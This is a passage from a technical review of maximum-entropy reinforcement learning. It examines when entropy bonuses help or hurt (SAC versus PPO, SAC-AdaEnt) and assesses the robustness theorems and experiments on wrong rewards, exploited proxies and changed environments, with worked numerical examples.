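They trained a second critic on the same experience as SAC's own, but left entropy out of its target. The two critics' values differed at critical moments. When the car was about to leave the path, SAC's critic gave a higher value to an action that took the car further off, because the policy was very random in the states that followed. The second critic gave its highest values to a small region of actions that braked and steered back, which included the action PPO had learned. With the quadrotor, SAC's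 policy failed to push upward against gravity, and the second critic again gave a higher value to an action close to PPO's. Both critics learned from the same data, so comparing them gives better evidence that later entropy distorted the values than comparing the scores does.

SAC was far better on the other three tasks. In Obstacle2D, the agent must reach a goal behind a wall. The reward for getting closer to the goal draws it toward the middle of the wall, where it gets stuck, although it could go around either end in a single step. PPO stopped in front of the wall and its policy became steadily less random, making it even less likely to find the way around. SAC's soft values favoured the ends of the wall, and it reached the goal.

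In Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing upright and stay there. Both algorithms learned the swing, but PPO's policy lost its randomness too early and the arm kept falling back. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward. At one stage of training, SAC made it lean forward even though the plain critic rated a more stable pose higher. Leaning forward was risky and worse for the policy at the time, but it led to faster hopping later. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the same distortion causes both the failures and the successes. It pulls the agent away from the action that currently looks best. This helps if a better solution lies elsewhere, but hurts if that action is one of the few that prevent failure.

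### Switching entropy off in selected states

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with a modified SAC called SAC-AdaEnt. It trains both a soft critic and a plain one, and in each state compares their values for several actions drawn from the current policy. If the two sets of values are similar, the actor uses the soft critic, and otherwise it uses the plain one. The actor keeps its own entropy term in either case, so in states where it switches to the plain critic, SAC-AdaEnt updates its policy as SACLite does. They also tried the change on soft Q-learning, the 2017 forerunner of SAC.

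| Average return (standard deviation) | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 (868) | −475 (245) | 3,484 (324) |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 (637) | −667 (233) | 2,572 (901) |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 (725) | −248 (45) | 3,285 (958) |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 (453) | −6,083 (1,632) | 2,998 (158) |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 (267) | −4,499 (864) | 3,116 (25) |

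The change raised both algorithms' average return on the vehicle and the quadrotor. SAC-AdaEnt steered and braked to bring the car back to the path and lifted the quadrotor toward its target. This test comes closer to isolating the entropy reward than the comparison with PPO, because most of the algorithm stays the same. But the results vary a lot between runs, and the gain over SAC on each task is smaller than the standard deviation of SAC's returns. Automatically tuning the temperature, with one value for all states, helped on the vehicle but hurt on the quadrotor.

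SAC-AdaEnt kept most of SAC's advantage on the tasks where SAC had already done well. On Hopper, its average was slightly lower than SAC's, with about three times the standard deviation. On Obstacle2D, the two were nearly equal, at 501.5 and 502.0. On Acrobot, SAC-AdaEnt averaged −36 to SAC's −45, but its results again had a wider spread.

SAC-AdaEnt compares the critics using cosine similarity, which treats the two sets of values as vectors and measures the angle between them. This is a weakness because adding the same constant to every value changes the similarity without changing how either critic ranks the branches. In the toy problem, the soft values of the two branches are −0.603 and −0.304, and the plain values are 0.99 and −0.99. Their similarity is −0.31, so SAC-AdaEnt would probably detect the conflict. If every value were higher by 100, the critics would still rank the branches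 in opposite orders, but the similarity would be 0.9999 and the method could miss the trap.

Zhang and colleagues present SAC-AdaEnt as a test of their explanation, not as a practical algorithm. It has to compare the two critics across the range of actions in each state, which becomes unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

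## Uncertain goals and wrong rewards

The losses calculated so far assume that the stated reward is correct. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) give two arguments for preferring the soft-optimal policy when that reward may be wrong. The first concerns an agent that keeps trying to reach a goal it can't identify, and the second an adversary that changes the reward after seeing the agent's policy.

### Searching for an unknown goal

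Suppose someone hides a cookie in one of two jars, the left with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.2. The agent opens one jar per attempt until it finds the cookie, which stays in the same jar throughout. If the agent always opens the left jar, it has an 0.8 probability of succeeding on the first attempt but otherwise never finds the cookie, so its expected number of attempts is infinite. Eysenbach and Levine compare the agent's task to that of a physician who tries treatments until the patient recovers, and to that of a household robot that has to guess what its user wants.

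If the agent opens jar i with probability πᵢ on every attempt, it needs 1/πᵢ attempts on average when the cookie is in that jar. Averaging over the jars gives

expected attempts = Σᵢ pᵢ/πᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the cookie is in jar i. Minimising this with a Lagrange multiplier makes pᵢ/πᵢ² equal for all jars, so the best πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio two to one. The agent should therefore open the left jar two thirds of the time, which takes 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) = 1.8 attempts on average.

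Probability matching, which means opening each jar as often as it contains the cookie, takes 2 attempts on average, the same as ignoring the probabilities and opening each jar half the time. Eysenbach and Levine cite evidence of probability matching in ants, bees, ducks, pigeons and people, and suggest that evolution favoured animals that handled uncertainty well. In their own calculation, however, the square-root policy needs fewer attempts than matching.

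To get the square-root policy from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning at α = 1, the designer sets the reward for opening jar i to ½ ln pᵢ. The rewards are −0.11 and −0.80, and their difference of ln 2 gives the required odds of two to one. Eysenbach and Levine checked the result on ten randomly generated five-armed bandits, using noisy rewards whose averages followed the same formula. The policy's expected number of attempts approached the minimum. This confirms the algebra, but only for the special reward, which they built into the experiment.

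### What the search argument assumes

A designer would more naturally give a reward of 1 for finding the cookie, so that the jars have expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 on the first attempt. At α = 0.1, the softmax policy for those rewards opens the less likely jar only once in about 400 attempts, and the search takes 82 attempts on average. A temperature of about 0.87 would give the square-root policy, but only because there are two jars. With three jars at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.87 gives the square-root policy's ratio between the first two jars, but the ratio between the last two requires 0.36, so no single temperature gives the best policy.

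Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their general proof doesn't show how to obtain the right reward. They argue that the proof still helps to explain why MaxEnt RL works well, since the method always minimises the expected number of attempts for some distribution over goals. But the same is true of every policy that gives each goal a positive probability, including the uniform policy. The bandit policy that pulls the better arm 73.1% of the time is the best search policy if that arm is the goal with probability 0.881. The argument supports this policy only if the designer believes something close to that.

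In tasks with several steps, they define success as reproducing a particular trajectory. If reaching a destination by any route counts as success, the soft-optimal policy can visit destinations in the wrong proportions. Suppose two destinations are equally likely to be the goal, but one route leads to the first and two lead to the second. If both destinations give the same reward, the policy takes each route a third of the time and needs 2.25 attempts on average to reach the goal, compared with 2 for a policy that visits each destination half the time.

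The agent must also have no memory of its failures. An agent that remembers opens the left jar first and then, if necessary, the right one. It needs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 attempts on average, without any randomness. With n equally likely jars, checking them in order takes (n + 1)/2 attempts on average, compared with n for the best policy without memory.

Eysenbach and Levine call this assumption "admittedly strong" and say that it is realistic when a failure gives no information about the true task. But a failure usually does give information if the goal stays the same. If someone moved the cookie before every attempt, choosing the jar with the same probabilities each time, past failures would give no information. Always opening the left jar would then take 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, and the square-root policy would take 1.67. Randomness helps only if the goal is fixed and the agent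 can't use its past failures. This can be true of a trained policy that sees only the current state and starts each episode afresh, but giving the policy a record of its past attempts would help more than randomness does.

The best policy also depends on the number of attempts allowed. With only one attempt, the agent should open the left jar. With two, the best policy without memory is probability matching, which finds the cookie 84% of the time, compared with 80% for always opening the left jar. An agent with memory always succeeds within two attempts. The argument also relies on all failures being equally bad and another attempt always being allowed. A physician whose wrong treatment could injure the patient faces a different problem, and choosing treatments at random may lead to worse results.

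### An adversary that changes the reward

A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to anyone who notices. Choosing at random prevents this, and Eysenbach and Levine apply the same idea to rewards. They imagine an adversary that sees the agent's policy and then replaces the reward function with the one from a permitted set, called the robust set, that gives the policy the lowest return. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set.

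For a suitable set, this worst case equals the MaxEnt RL objective. In a single decision, the adversary chooses any probability distribution q over the actions and replaces the reward r(a) with r(a) − α ln q(a). The average of −ln q(a) under the policy π is never less than the policy's entropy H(π), and equals it when q = π. The lowest expected reward the adversary can force is therefore Σₐ π(a) r(a) + αH(π). The same argument applies in each state of a longer task. It extends a 2004 result by Grünwald and Dawid, who showed that a maximum-entropy distribution gives the best worst-case score in certain prediction problems.

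In this version of the theorem, every altered reward is at least as high as the original, because a probability is never greater than 1 and so −α ln q(a) is never negative. Eysenbach and Levine concede that the rewards in the set are individually "easier" than the original one. In the two-armed bandit with rewards of 2 and 1 at α = 1, the soft-optimal policy is guaranteed 2.313, which is more than any policy can earn under the original rewards. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the original rewards, or an error that makes the true reward lower than the original.

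Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give the adversary a budget ε instead. For a single decision at α = 1, the altered reward r̃ must satisfy

ln Σₐ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε.

Over many steps, the condition applies to the total over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes where the agent often goes and small ones elsewhere. The worst-case return is the entropy objective minus ε, because lowering every reward by the same amount uses up that much of the budget and lowers the return just as much. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the worst case equals the entropy objective for some positive ε, but the two are equal only when ε is zero. The original reward enters the set once ε reaches ln n, where n is the number of actions.

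### Bringing the original reward into the set

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, resolve the difficulty by using the KL divergence from a reference policy instead of entropy. With a uniform reference, this lowers the objective by α ln n at each step, which changes the guarantee but usually not the soft-optimal policy. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a, with a negative value for an increase. The permitted changes are those for which

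(1/n) Σₐ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1.

If the adversary changes no rewards, each exponential equals 1, so the original reward is in the set, on its boundary. To lower the reward for one action, the adversary has to raise the reward for another. Because the exponential gives reductions more weight than increases, the adversary can lower any one reward by at most α ln n, even if it raises all the others without limit.

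In the bandit at α = 1, the soft-optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.731 and an entropy of 0.582 nats. Its KL divergence from the uniform policy is 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111, so its guaranteed reward is 1.731 − 0.111 = 1.620. The adversary holds it to this amount by lowering the better arm's reward by 0.380 and raising the other's by 0.620, which makes both rewards 1.620. If the agent always pulls the better arm, the adversary can lower that arm's reward almost to 2 − ln 2 = 1.307 by raising the other arm's reward without limit. Compared with always pulling the better arm, the soft-optimal policy therefore earns 0.269 less under the original rewards and 0.313 more in the worst case.

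| Temperature α | Reward given up under the original rewards | Guarantee for the soft-optimal policy | Guarantee for always pulling the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1.931 | 1.931 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 1.620 | 1.307 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 1.512 | −4.931 |

Each row has a different robust set. The guarantee falls as the temperature rises because it covers larger changes to the rewards. At α = 0.1 the adversary can hardly change the rewards, and the soft-optimal policy hardly differs from the deterministic one. Eysenbach and Levine concluded in 2019 that a higher temperature shrinks the robust set, which they found "somewhat surprising". Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this result to leaving out the reference policy, and show that a higher temperature enlarges the set when the reference is included.

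They illustrate the result for longer tasks with a grid world where the agent gets 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In a square next to the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving to the pill and raises the reward for moving toward the water. For the soft-optimal policy, the amount subtracted from each action's reward equals its soft Q-value minus the soft value of the state, both calculated with the KL penalty. This makes every action in a state worth the same to the agent. Ortega and Lee had described this indifference for single decisions in 2014.

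The best defence depends on the shape of the robust set, and sometimes it is a policy with no randomness. Brekelmans and colleagues work through a choice between two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, using a relative of the Tsallis entropy in place of the KL divergence. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy with the best worst case always takes the first action. The adversary's best response lowers that action's reward to 1.05 and raises the other's to 0.95, so the first action still has the higher reward.

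### When the reward depends on the policy

The adversary has an advantage because it moves after the agent. If it had to fix both of the bandit's rewards at 1.620 before the agent chose a policy, always pulling the first arm would also earn 1.620. That policy does worse in the theorem only because the adversary can respond to it with a different change to the rewards.

A designer who is unsure about a fixed reward, but can assign probabilities to the possibilities, doesn't face such an opponent. Suppose the rewards for the bandit's two arms are equally likely to be (2, 1) or (0.5, 1.2). The averages are 1.25 and 1.1, so the agent maximises its expected reward by always pulling the first arm. The same holds for longer tasks if the agent learns nothing about the true reward while acting. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the designer can average the candidate reward functions, and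 some deterministic policy is optimal for the average. The soft-optimal policy's better guarantee matters if the reward responds to the agent's behaviour, for example because people learn to exploit its habits, or if the designer judges policies by their worst case instead of their average.

The experiments on wrong rewards mostly test agents on the worst-case reward defined by the theorem itself. In the 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per method. They compared MaxEnt RL with an ordinary policy-gradient method and with fictitious play, which trains against a changing worst-case reward. MaxEnt RL and the ordinary method both earned high returns on the original reward, but only MaxEnt RL did well on the worst-case reward, r(s, a) − ln π(a|s). The average of that reward is the original reward plus the policy's entropy, which is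 what MaxEnt RL maximises, up to the weight on entropy. The result therefore shows that the algorithm optimised its objective, but gives little evidence of how the agent would perform if a designer had made a typical mistake in the reward.

In the 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine tested reward errors that did not come from the entropy formula. They generated ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five candidate reward functions, and looked for a policy with a high worst-case reward across the candidates. To find one, they searched for a pessimistic reward function whose robust set contained all five candidates, then computed the soft-optimal policy for it. On average, this policy achieved 0.91 of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 0.60 for choosing arms uniformly and 0.56 for optimising the lowest candidate reward for each arm. The method did well because the researchers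 knew the candidates in advance and built the reward around them, whereas adding an entropy term to a single proxy reward does not use that information.

They also proved that for every set of reward functions, there is some reward whose soft-optimal policy has the best worst-case performance across that set. Their proof constructs that reward from the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so the designer has to solve the robust problem first. As Brekelmans and colleagues describe, Derman, Geist and Mannor took a more direct approach in 2021, starting from the errors the designer wants to guard against and deriving the penalty from them.

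### An exploited proxy

Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that their result is particularly relevant when an agent learns from an estimated reward, as in inverse reinforcement learning or learning from human preferences. A common failure in these settings is for the agent to find an action with a high estimated reward but little real value. Training can have much the same effect as an adversary, even though the errors in the estimate don't respond to the agent. This is because the agent searches for actions with high estimated rewards, which are disproportionately those whose value is overestimated.

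Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 actions. Ten good actions have a proxy reward and a true reward of 1, 989 worthless actions have 0 for both, and one exploit has a proxy reward of 3 but a true reward of 0. The policy that maximizes proxy reward always takes the exploit, so it earns a true reward of 0.

Writing x for exp(1/α), the softmax policy takes a good action with probability

10x/(10x + 989 + x³).

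The share of good actions is therefore also the policy's average true reward. It peaks at only 5.1%, when x³ = 989/2 (a temperature of about 0.48).

| Temperature α | Good actions | Worthless actions | Exploit | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 0.015 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 95.4% | 1.9% | 0.084 |
| 0.48 | 5.1% | 62.3% | 32.6% | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 2.85 |
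| 0.1 | under 0.00001% | under 0.00001% | almost 100% | 3.00 |

As the temperature falls, the proxy reward rises to 3, while the true reward rises at first and then collapses. This is the usual pattern of an over-optimised proxy. A high temperature prevents the collapse mainly by making the agent choose almost at random among worthless actions. The entropy term depends only on the actions' probabilities, so it can't distinguish the good actions from the exploit, and the proxy ranks the exploit higher.

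The entropy term helps more when the proxy overrates the exploit only slightly. If the exploit's proxy reward is 1.5, the best temperature raises the share of good actions to 35%. If it is 1.1, the share reaches 80% at a temperature of about 0.12, while the reward-optimal policy still always takes the exploit. At 1.1, the ten good actions have nearly the same proxy reward as the exploit, so spreading probability over these eleven actions keeps most of the true reward.

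A designer who knows the highest legitimate reward can produce similar conditions by capping the proxy at that value. With a cap of 1, the exploit ties with the good actions. The softmax policy at α = 0.1 takes a good action 91% of the time, while a deterministic policy that breaks the tie arbitrarily might always take the exploit. Here the cap removes most of the proxy's error, and the entropy term hedges against the rest.

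A better reference policy also helps, because it supplies information about sensible behaviour that the proxy lacks. Suppose the designer replaces the uniform reference with one that takes good actions half the time and the exploit once in a million times. At α = 0.3, the policy with a KL penalty takes a good action 96% of the time. But at α = 0.1, the exploit's proxy reward outweighs its rarity in the reference, and the agent takes the exploit almost every time.

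### Errors the guarantee covers

The theorem offers little protection in the main example because of the condition that defines the robust set. Let Δ(a) now be the proxy reward for an action minus its true reward. The guarantee covers the true reward only if the average of exp(Δ(a)/α) is at most 1, so underrated actions must offset any overrated ones. The example has one overrated action and no underrated ones, so the average exceeds 1 at every temperature. The same is true of any proxy that overrates some actions and underrates none, such as a delivery robot's reward that omits the danger of a staircase.

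A weaker guarantee still holds outside the set. The true expected reward is at least the guaranteed value minus

α ln( (1/n) Σₐ exp(Δ(a)/α) ),

because adding this amount to every true reward brings them into the set. At α = 0.48 in the exploit example, the guaranteed value is 0.222 and the correction is 0.200, so the bound promises a true reward of about 0.02. The actual figure is 0.051. The bound is correct, but it would be little comfort to a designer who could have had 1.

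The correction is small if the errors are small compared with α, or if only a tiny share of actions have moderately large errors. A large error on even one action can put the true reward outside the set. For a robot choosing among four actions at α = 0.1, the adversary in the theorem can lower the reward for one action by at most 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. If the proxy reward omits damage worth 1,000, the true reward is far outside the set. Raising α enough to cover that error would make the robot choose almost at random.

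Even when the true reward is in the set, the soft-optimal policy may not be the best choice. In an example from the 2021 paper, an action can be any number from −10 to 10, and the penalty is its squared distance from a preferred action. Under the true reward, the preferred action is different and the penalty is half the squared distance. With a uniform reference and α = 1, the true reward is in the set if the preferred action has moved by no more than about 1.44 and isn't near the ends of the range.

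The soft-optimal policy is then a Gaussian around the original preferred action with a variance of ½. Under the true reward, always taking the original preferred action loses half the squared shift. The Gaussian loses 0.25 more because its randomness adds to the average squared distance, so the deterministic policy gets a higher return for every shift in this family. The soft-optimal policy is guaranteed a minimum return over the whole set, and no other policy has a higher minimum. This guarantee doesn't determine which policy is better for the particular error the designer has made.

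### Rare but very large errors

When a problem has many actions, the proxy reward may be very wrong for a few of them. How much a KL penalty helps then depends on how quickly the probability of an error under the reference policy falls as the error grows. The correction to the guarantee contains the average of exp(Δ/α). If the probability of an error larger than t falls exponentially in t, this average is finite at a high enough temperature. If the probability falls only as a power of t, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, the average is infinite at every temperature and the guarantee no longer holds.

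A policy can also exploit heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward while staying close to the reference. Suppose it moves 1% of its probability to the most overrated actions, which the reference takes once in 100 million choices. This adds at most 0.01 × ln(10⁸), or 0.18 nats, to the KL divergence. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the proxy reward rises by about 0.19, so at α = 1 the penalty cancels nearly all of the gain. If the probability of an error larger than t is instead 1/t² (for t above 1), the proxy reward rises by about 200, while the penalty is only 18 even at α = 100.

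If the errors are unrelated to the true reward, this shift doesn't improve the true reward. The policy can increase its proxy reward without limit by choosing ever rarer actions, while its KL divergence from the reference stays small. A small divergence is therefore no evidence that a high proxy reward reflects a high true reward. With a finite set of actions, the errors can't be infinite, but the largest may still be far too big for any useful temperature to offset. A cap on the proxy reward limits the errors directly, whereas an entropy bonus or KL penalty only limits how much probability the agent concentrates on the actions with large errors.

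No experiment in these three papers trains an agent on a proxy reward with a hidden exploit and then scores it on the intended reward. The best support for using an entropy term when the reward is wrong is therefore theoretical, and it applies to errors that are moderate compared with the temperature or that offset one another across actions.

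## Changes in the environment

An agent with a correct reward can still fail if the environment changes after training. A robot may meet a new obstacle, carry a heavier load or find its target in a different place. Advocates of MaxEnt RL argue that soft-optimal policies are more robust to such changes. Their main support comes from Eysenbach and Levine (2021), who prove a theorem about altered dynamics and report experiments on simulated robot tasks.

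### Many routes instead of one

A soft-optimal policy spreads its probability over every good way of doing a task, so some of those ways may still work after the environment changes. If roadworks close one of the three equally good routes in Ziebart's example and a soft-optimal driver can't find out in advance, the driver still succeeds on two trips in three. A driver who always takes the same route succeeds every time or never, depending on which route is closed. In a 2021 blog post, Eysenbach adds that a policy that acts randomly during training practises recovering from disturbances because its own actions keep causing them.

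Choosing a route at random improves the worst case, but not necessarily the average. If the closed route is equally likely to be any of the three, a driver with a fixed route also has a two-in-three chance of arriving. On a single attempt, random choice does better only if closures tend to hit the fixed route, as they would if an adversary chose them or an experimenter put an obstacle on the shortest path. Random choice also helps when the driver can try again, since a driver with a fixed route would fail again.

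### From altered dynamics to altered rewards

Let p(s′|s, a) be the probability of each next state during training, and p̃(s′|s, a) the probability after the change. An adversary sees the policy and then picks p̃ from a robust set. Eysenbach and Levine look for a lower bound on the return under p̃ for an undiscounted task of T steps with α = 1. They turn the problem into the earlier one, in which the adversary changes the reward.

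They start from the logarithm of the expected return, so every reward has to be positive. Weighting each trajectory by the ratio of its probabilities under p̃ and p turns the expectation into an average over the training environment. Jensen's inequality allows them to move the logarithm inside this average. A second use of it replaces the logarithm of the average reward with the average of the logarithms. The result is the lower bound

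ln T + E[ Σₜ ( (1/T) ln r(sₜ, aₜ) − ln( p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) / p̃(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) ) ) ].

The change in dynamics now appears only as an amount subtracted from the reward at each step. In the theorem about altered rewards, the adversary's subtractions led to the entropy of the policy. Here they depend on the next state as well as the action, so they lead to the entropy of the policy plus the entropy of the next state. This gives the pessimistic reward

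r̄(s, a) = (1/T) ln r(s, a) + H[s′|s, a].

The MaxEnt RL objective with r̄ in place of r is a lower bound on the worst case (Theorem 4.2). The logarithm in r̄ makes low rewards count heavily. A fall in r from 1 to 0.01 lowers ln r by 4.6, whereas a rise from 1 to 2 adds only 0.69. The second term of r̄ favours states where the environment itself is noisy, which should make the policy harder for the adversary to exploit.

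The robust set contains the dynamics whose divergence from the training dynamics, averaged over training trajectories, is at most a budget ε. For one trajectory the divergence is

d = Σₜ ln Σ_{a′} Σ_{s′} p(s′|sₜ, a′) / p̃(s′|sₜ, a′),

with integrals instead of sums for continuous states and actions. It is large if a transition that was common in training becomes rare. Because the budget applies to an average, the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. A lemma states that ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a designer can enlarge the robust set by raising the temperature.

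In their worked example, the next state follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary increases the standard deviation to √2 and shifts the mean by β. The shift uses ½β² nats of the budget per step, in addition to a fixed amount, so a shift of 1 uses half a nat and a shift of 2 uses two nats. They point out that the divergence would be infinite if the adversary shifted the mean without adding noise.

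### How much the bound guarantees

Eysenbach and Levine state that MaxEnt RL is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. To get a guarantee for r, the designer must train on r̄, and computing r̄ requires knowing how noisy the dynamics are unless the noise is the same everywhere. A designer who trains on an ordinary reward R gets a guarantee for a different reward, which is proportional to exp(T × R) if the noise is constant. In a 100-step task, lowering R by 1 divides this guaranteed reward by about 10⁴³.

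The factor 1/T also makes the entropy term very strong, because maximising r̄ plus entropy is equivalent to maximising ln r at a temperature of T. If one first action leads to rewards ten times as large as another's throughout a 100-step task, its advantage is only about 2.3 nats, so the agent takes it about ten times as often.

Another limitation they give is that MaxEnt RL may not be robust to the changes allowed by the usual sets in robust control, which differ from their robust set. The usual sets typically bound the KL divergence between the old and new dynamics, or come from H-infinity control, a classical method for limiting the worst effect of a disturbance.

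The inequality in the theorem is also too strong as printed. Suppose a task has one step and a reward that is always 1, with two equally likely actions and two equally likely next states. The left side of the inequality, which counts both reward and policy entropy, is 1 + ln 2 = 1.69 under any dynamics. The right side is exp(ln 2 + ln 2) = 4, so the inequality fails for every robust set that isn't empty. The proof seems to go wrong where it replaces the budget with a penalty, because it doesn't subtract ε afterwards. Restoring that term gives

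worst-case return ≥ T exp( E[average of ln r] + total entropy − ε ),

where the total entropy covers the actions and next states of the whole episode. In the one-step example, the original dynamics enter the set at ε = ln 4, and the bound is then exactly 1, the true return. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar bound for the entropy of the states an agent visits, and theirs does subtract ε.

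With the correction, every extra nat of budget divides the guarantee by 2.7. The set is also empty unless the budget is large. Each of n actions contributes at least 1 to the sum inside the divergence, so d is at least T ln n even if nothing has changed. The policy's entropy reaches T ln n only if the policy is uniform, so the lemma's lower bound on ε doesn't show that the set contains any dynamics. In a deterministic task with 100 steps and four actions, suppose the policy has an entropy of 1 nat per step. The smallest budget that admits the original dynamics then exceeds the policy's total entropy by 38.6 nats, which multiplies the guarantee by about 10⁻¹⁷. So in long tasks the corrected bound is of little use unless the policy is close to uniform.

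Adding a solid obstacle takes the environment outside the robust set, because some transitions become impossible. There p̃ is zero where p was positive, so the divergence is infinite. Making the robot heavier in a deterministic simulator has the same effect, because the old next state no longer occurs. Experiments with obstacles and altered masses can support the general claim that MaxEnt RL is robust, but they don't test the theorem.

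Ashlag and colleagues also prove that no entropy objective can exactly equal the worst-case return under changes in the dynamics, as it can for changes in the reward. If the reward is the same everywhere, changing the dynamics can't change the return, so the entropy term would have to be zero. Because that term doesn't depend on the reward, it would have to be zero for every other reward too. At best, an entropy objective can give a lower bound on the worst-case return.

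An entropy term can also make rare bad outcomes more common when the environment is random. Suppose one action always returns 1, while another returns 2 with probability 0.99 and −99 otherwise, for an average of 0.99. The reward-optimal policy always takes the first action. At α = 1, the soft-optimal policy takes the second almost half the time, and its average return in the worst 1% of episodes is about −49.

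### The 2021 experiments

Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal without obstacles, then placed three small blocks across the direct path. The policy trained with a negligible entropy term almost always hit the blocks, while the MaxEnt policy often went around them. According to the appendix, both policies came from the same code, with temperatures of 0.00001 and 0.01 respectively, so entropy is the likely cause of the difference. But the blocks stood where they would most hinder a policy that always took the direct route. The result also depends on sampling from the policy, since an agent that always took the mean action would follow a single route from a given starting point.

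In a second test on the same task, the puck was moved in a random direction after 20 steps, by varying distances, with 100 episodes for each policy and distance. Policies trained with different temperatures all did well when the puck stayed in place, but only the one with the highest temperature coped with the larger displacements. This fits the idea that a higher temperature protects against larger changes, though the theorem may or may not explain the result.

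The peg insertion task came closest to a worst-case test. For each policy, a search algorithm looked for the hole position that made it fail most often. If the hole could move by no more than 1 cm, both policies always succeeded. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the MaxEnt policy still solved the task, and beyond that neither did. Eysenbach reports in his blog post that at 2 cm the MaxEnt policy succeeded 95% of the time and the ordinary policy almost never did. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps and ended as soon as the peg was in the hole, so a policy that moved around at random had time for many attempts. Part of the MaxEnt policy's advantage may therefore come from random searching, as with the cookie jars.

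Eysenbach and Levine used a navigation task to test whether adding noise to an ordinary policy would work as well as MaxEnt RL. The agent had 48 steps to cross a plane from the top left to the bottom right, with a penalty of 10 for every step in certain regions. The MaxEnt policy was nearly deterministic beside those regions and more random in the second half of the episode. When an L-shaped obstacle was added, the MaxEnt policy often found a way around it, while the ordinary policy always collided with it. Gaussian noise helped the ordinary policy get past the obstacle but also pushed it into the penalised regions. MaxEnt RL had an advantage here because it learned where randomness would reduce reward only slightly.

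They also compared MaxEnt RL with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two robust methods that Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2019. Both train the agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. The tests changed the masses of simulated walking and running robots. They trained MaxEnt RL five times at each temperature and tested each run for 30 episodes. At a high temperature, MaxEnt RL was competitive with both methods and sometimes better.

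Those methods used an older algorithm, DDPG, so the comparison also reflects SAC's advantages. Eysenbach and Levine tried giving the older methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration noise, and found no significant improvement overall. The main exception was the one-legged Hopper, where PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method at high masses. These results reduce the concern about the older algorithm but don't remove it. Running SAC against the same adversary would have been a more direct test.

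Eysenbach and Levine emphasise that robustness appeared only with relatively large temperatures. What counts as large depends on the task's rewards. They used 0.01 for pushing the puck and 10 for a task in which a robot presses a button whose apparent position has shifted. Someone who sets a small temperature to limit the bias toward randomness shouldn't expect the robustness seen in these experiments. Raising the temperature brings the losses of a more random policy, which Zhang and colleagues found to be severe for tasks that need precise actions, such as flying the quadrotor.

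### Walls, scattered obstacles and noisy sensors

Ashlag and colleagues tested the intuition about many routes more systematically. They trained agents to cross an empty 8 × 8 grid. They ran each method 25 times and tested each trained policy for 200 episodes. Some agents had no entropy term, some had a bonus for policy entropy, and some had a bonus for the entropy of the states they visited, plus a small bonus for policy entropy. For each kind of bonus, they chose the largest weight that reduced performance in the original grid by less than 5%.

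Which bonus worked better depended on the type of change. With small obstacles scattered over the grid, agents trained without an entropy bonus did poorly and both bonuses helped, with policy entropy slightly ahead. With a large wall, state entropy was clearly better than policy entropy. It was also better on the pushing task when a wall blocked the puck's usual path. Ashlag and colleagues explain that policy entropy typically adds variation along one dominant path, so the agent can get around a small obstacle but not a large one.

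This conflicts with the example of a soft-optimal driver who uses all three routes equally. One possible reason is that the experiments used PPO and A2C, a similar policy-gradient algorithm. If they used the standard entropy bonuses of these algorithms, the bonuses did not reward the agents for reaching states that offered more choices later. A test with SAC would show whether the full maximum-entropy objective does better against walls.

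One weakness of state entropy is that the agent has to estimate it from the states in a batch of episodes. With only four episodes per estimate, state entropy could do worse than policy entropy in the altered environment. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a designer who tested only there wouldn't notice the problem.

In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) studied sensor noise instead of altered dynamics. They trained PPO to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with ten runs for each of five entropy coefficients. They then added noise to the agents' observations and measured how much performance fell. Starting with a moderate entropy coefficient made the policies more robust on both systems. The largest coefficient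 helped further on the Lorenz system but made the policies less robust on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system.

In these experiments the entropy coefficient fell to zero a quarter of the way through training. All the agents then trained on the same objective, without entropy, so a change in the optimal policy can't explain the difference in robustness. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues connect the difference to the solutions that training found, because the more robust policies tended to have smaller network weights and to respond more smoothly to changes in their parameters. At least for sensor noise, then, a temporary entropy bonus can give some robustness without a lasting bias toward random actions.

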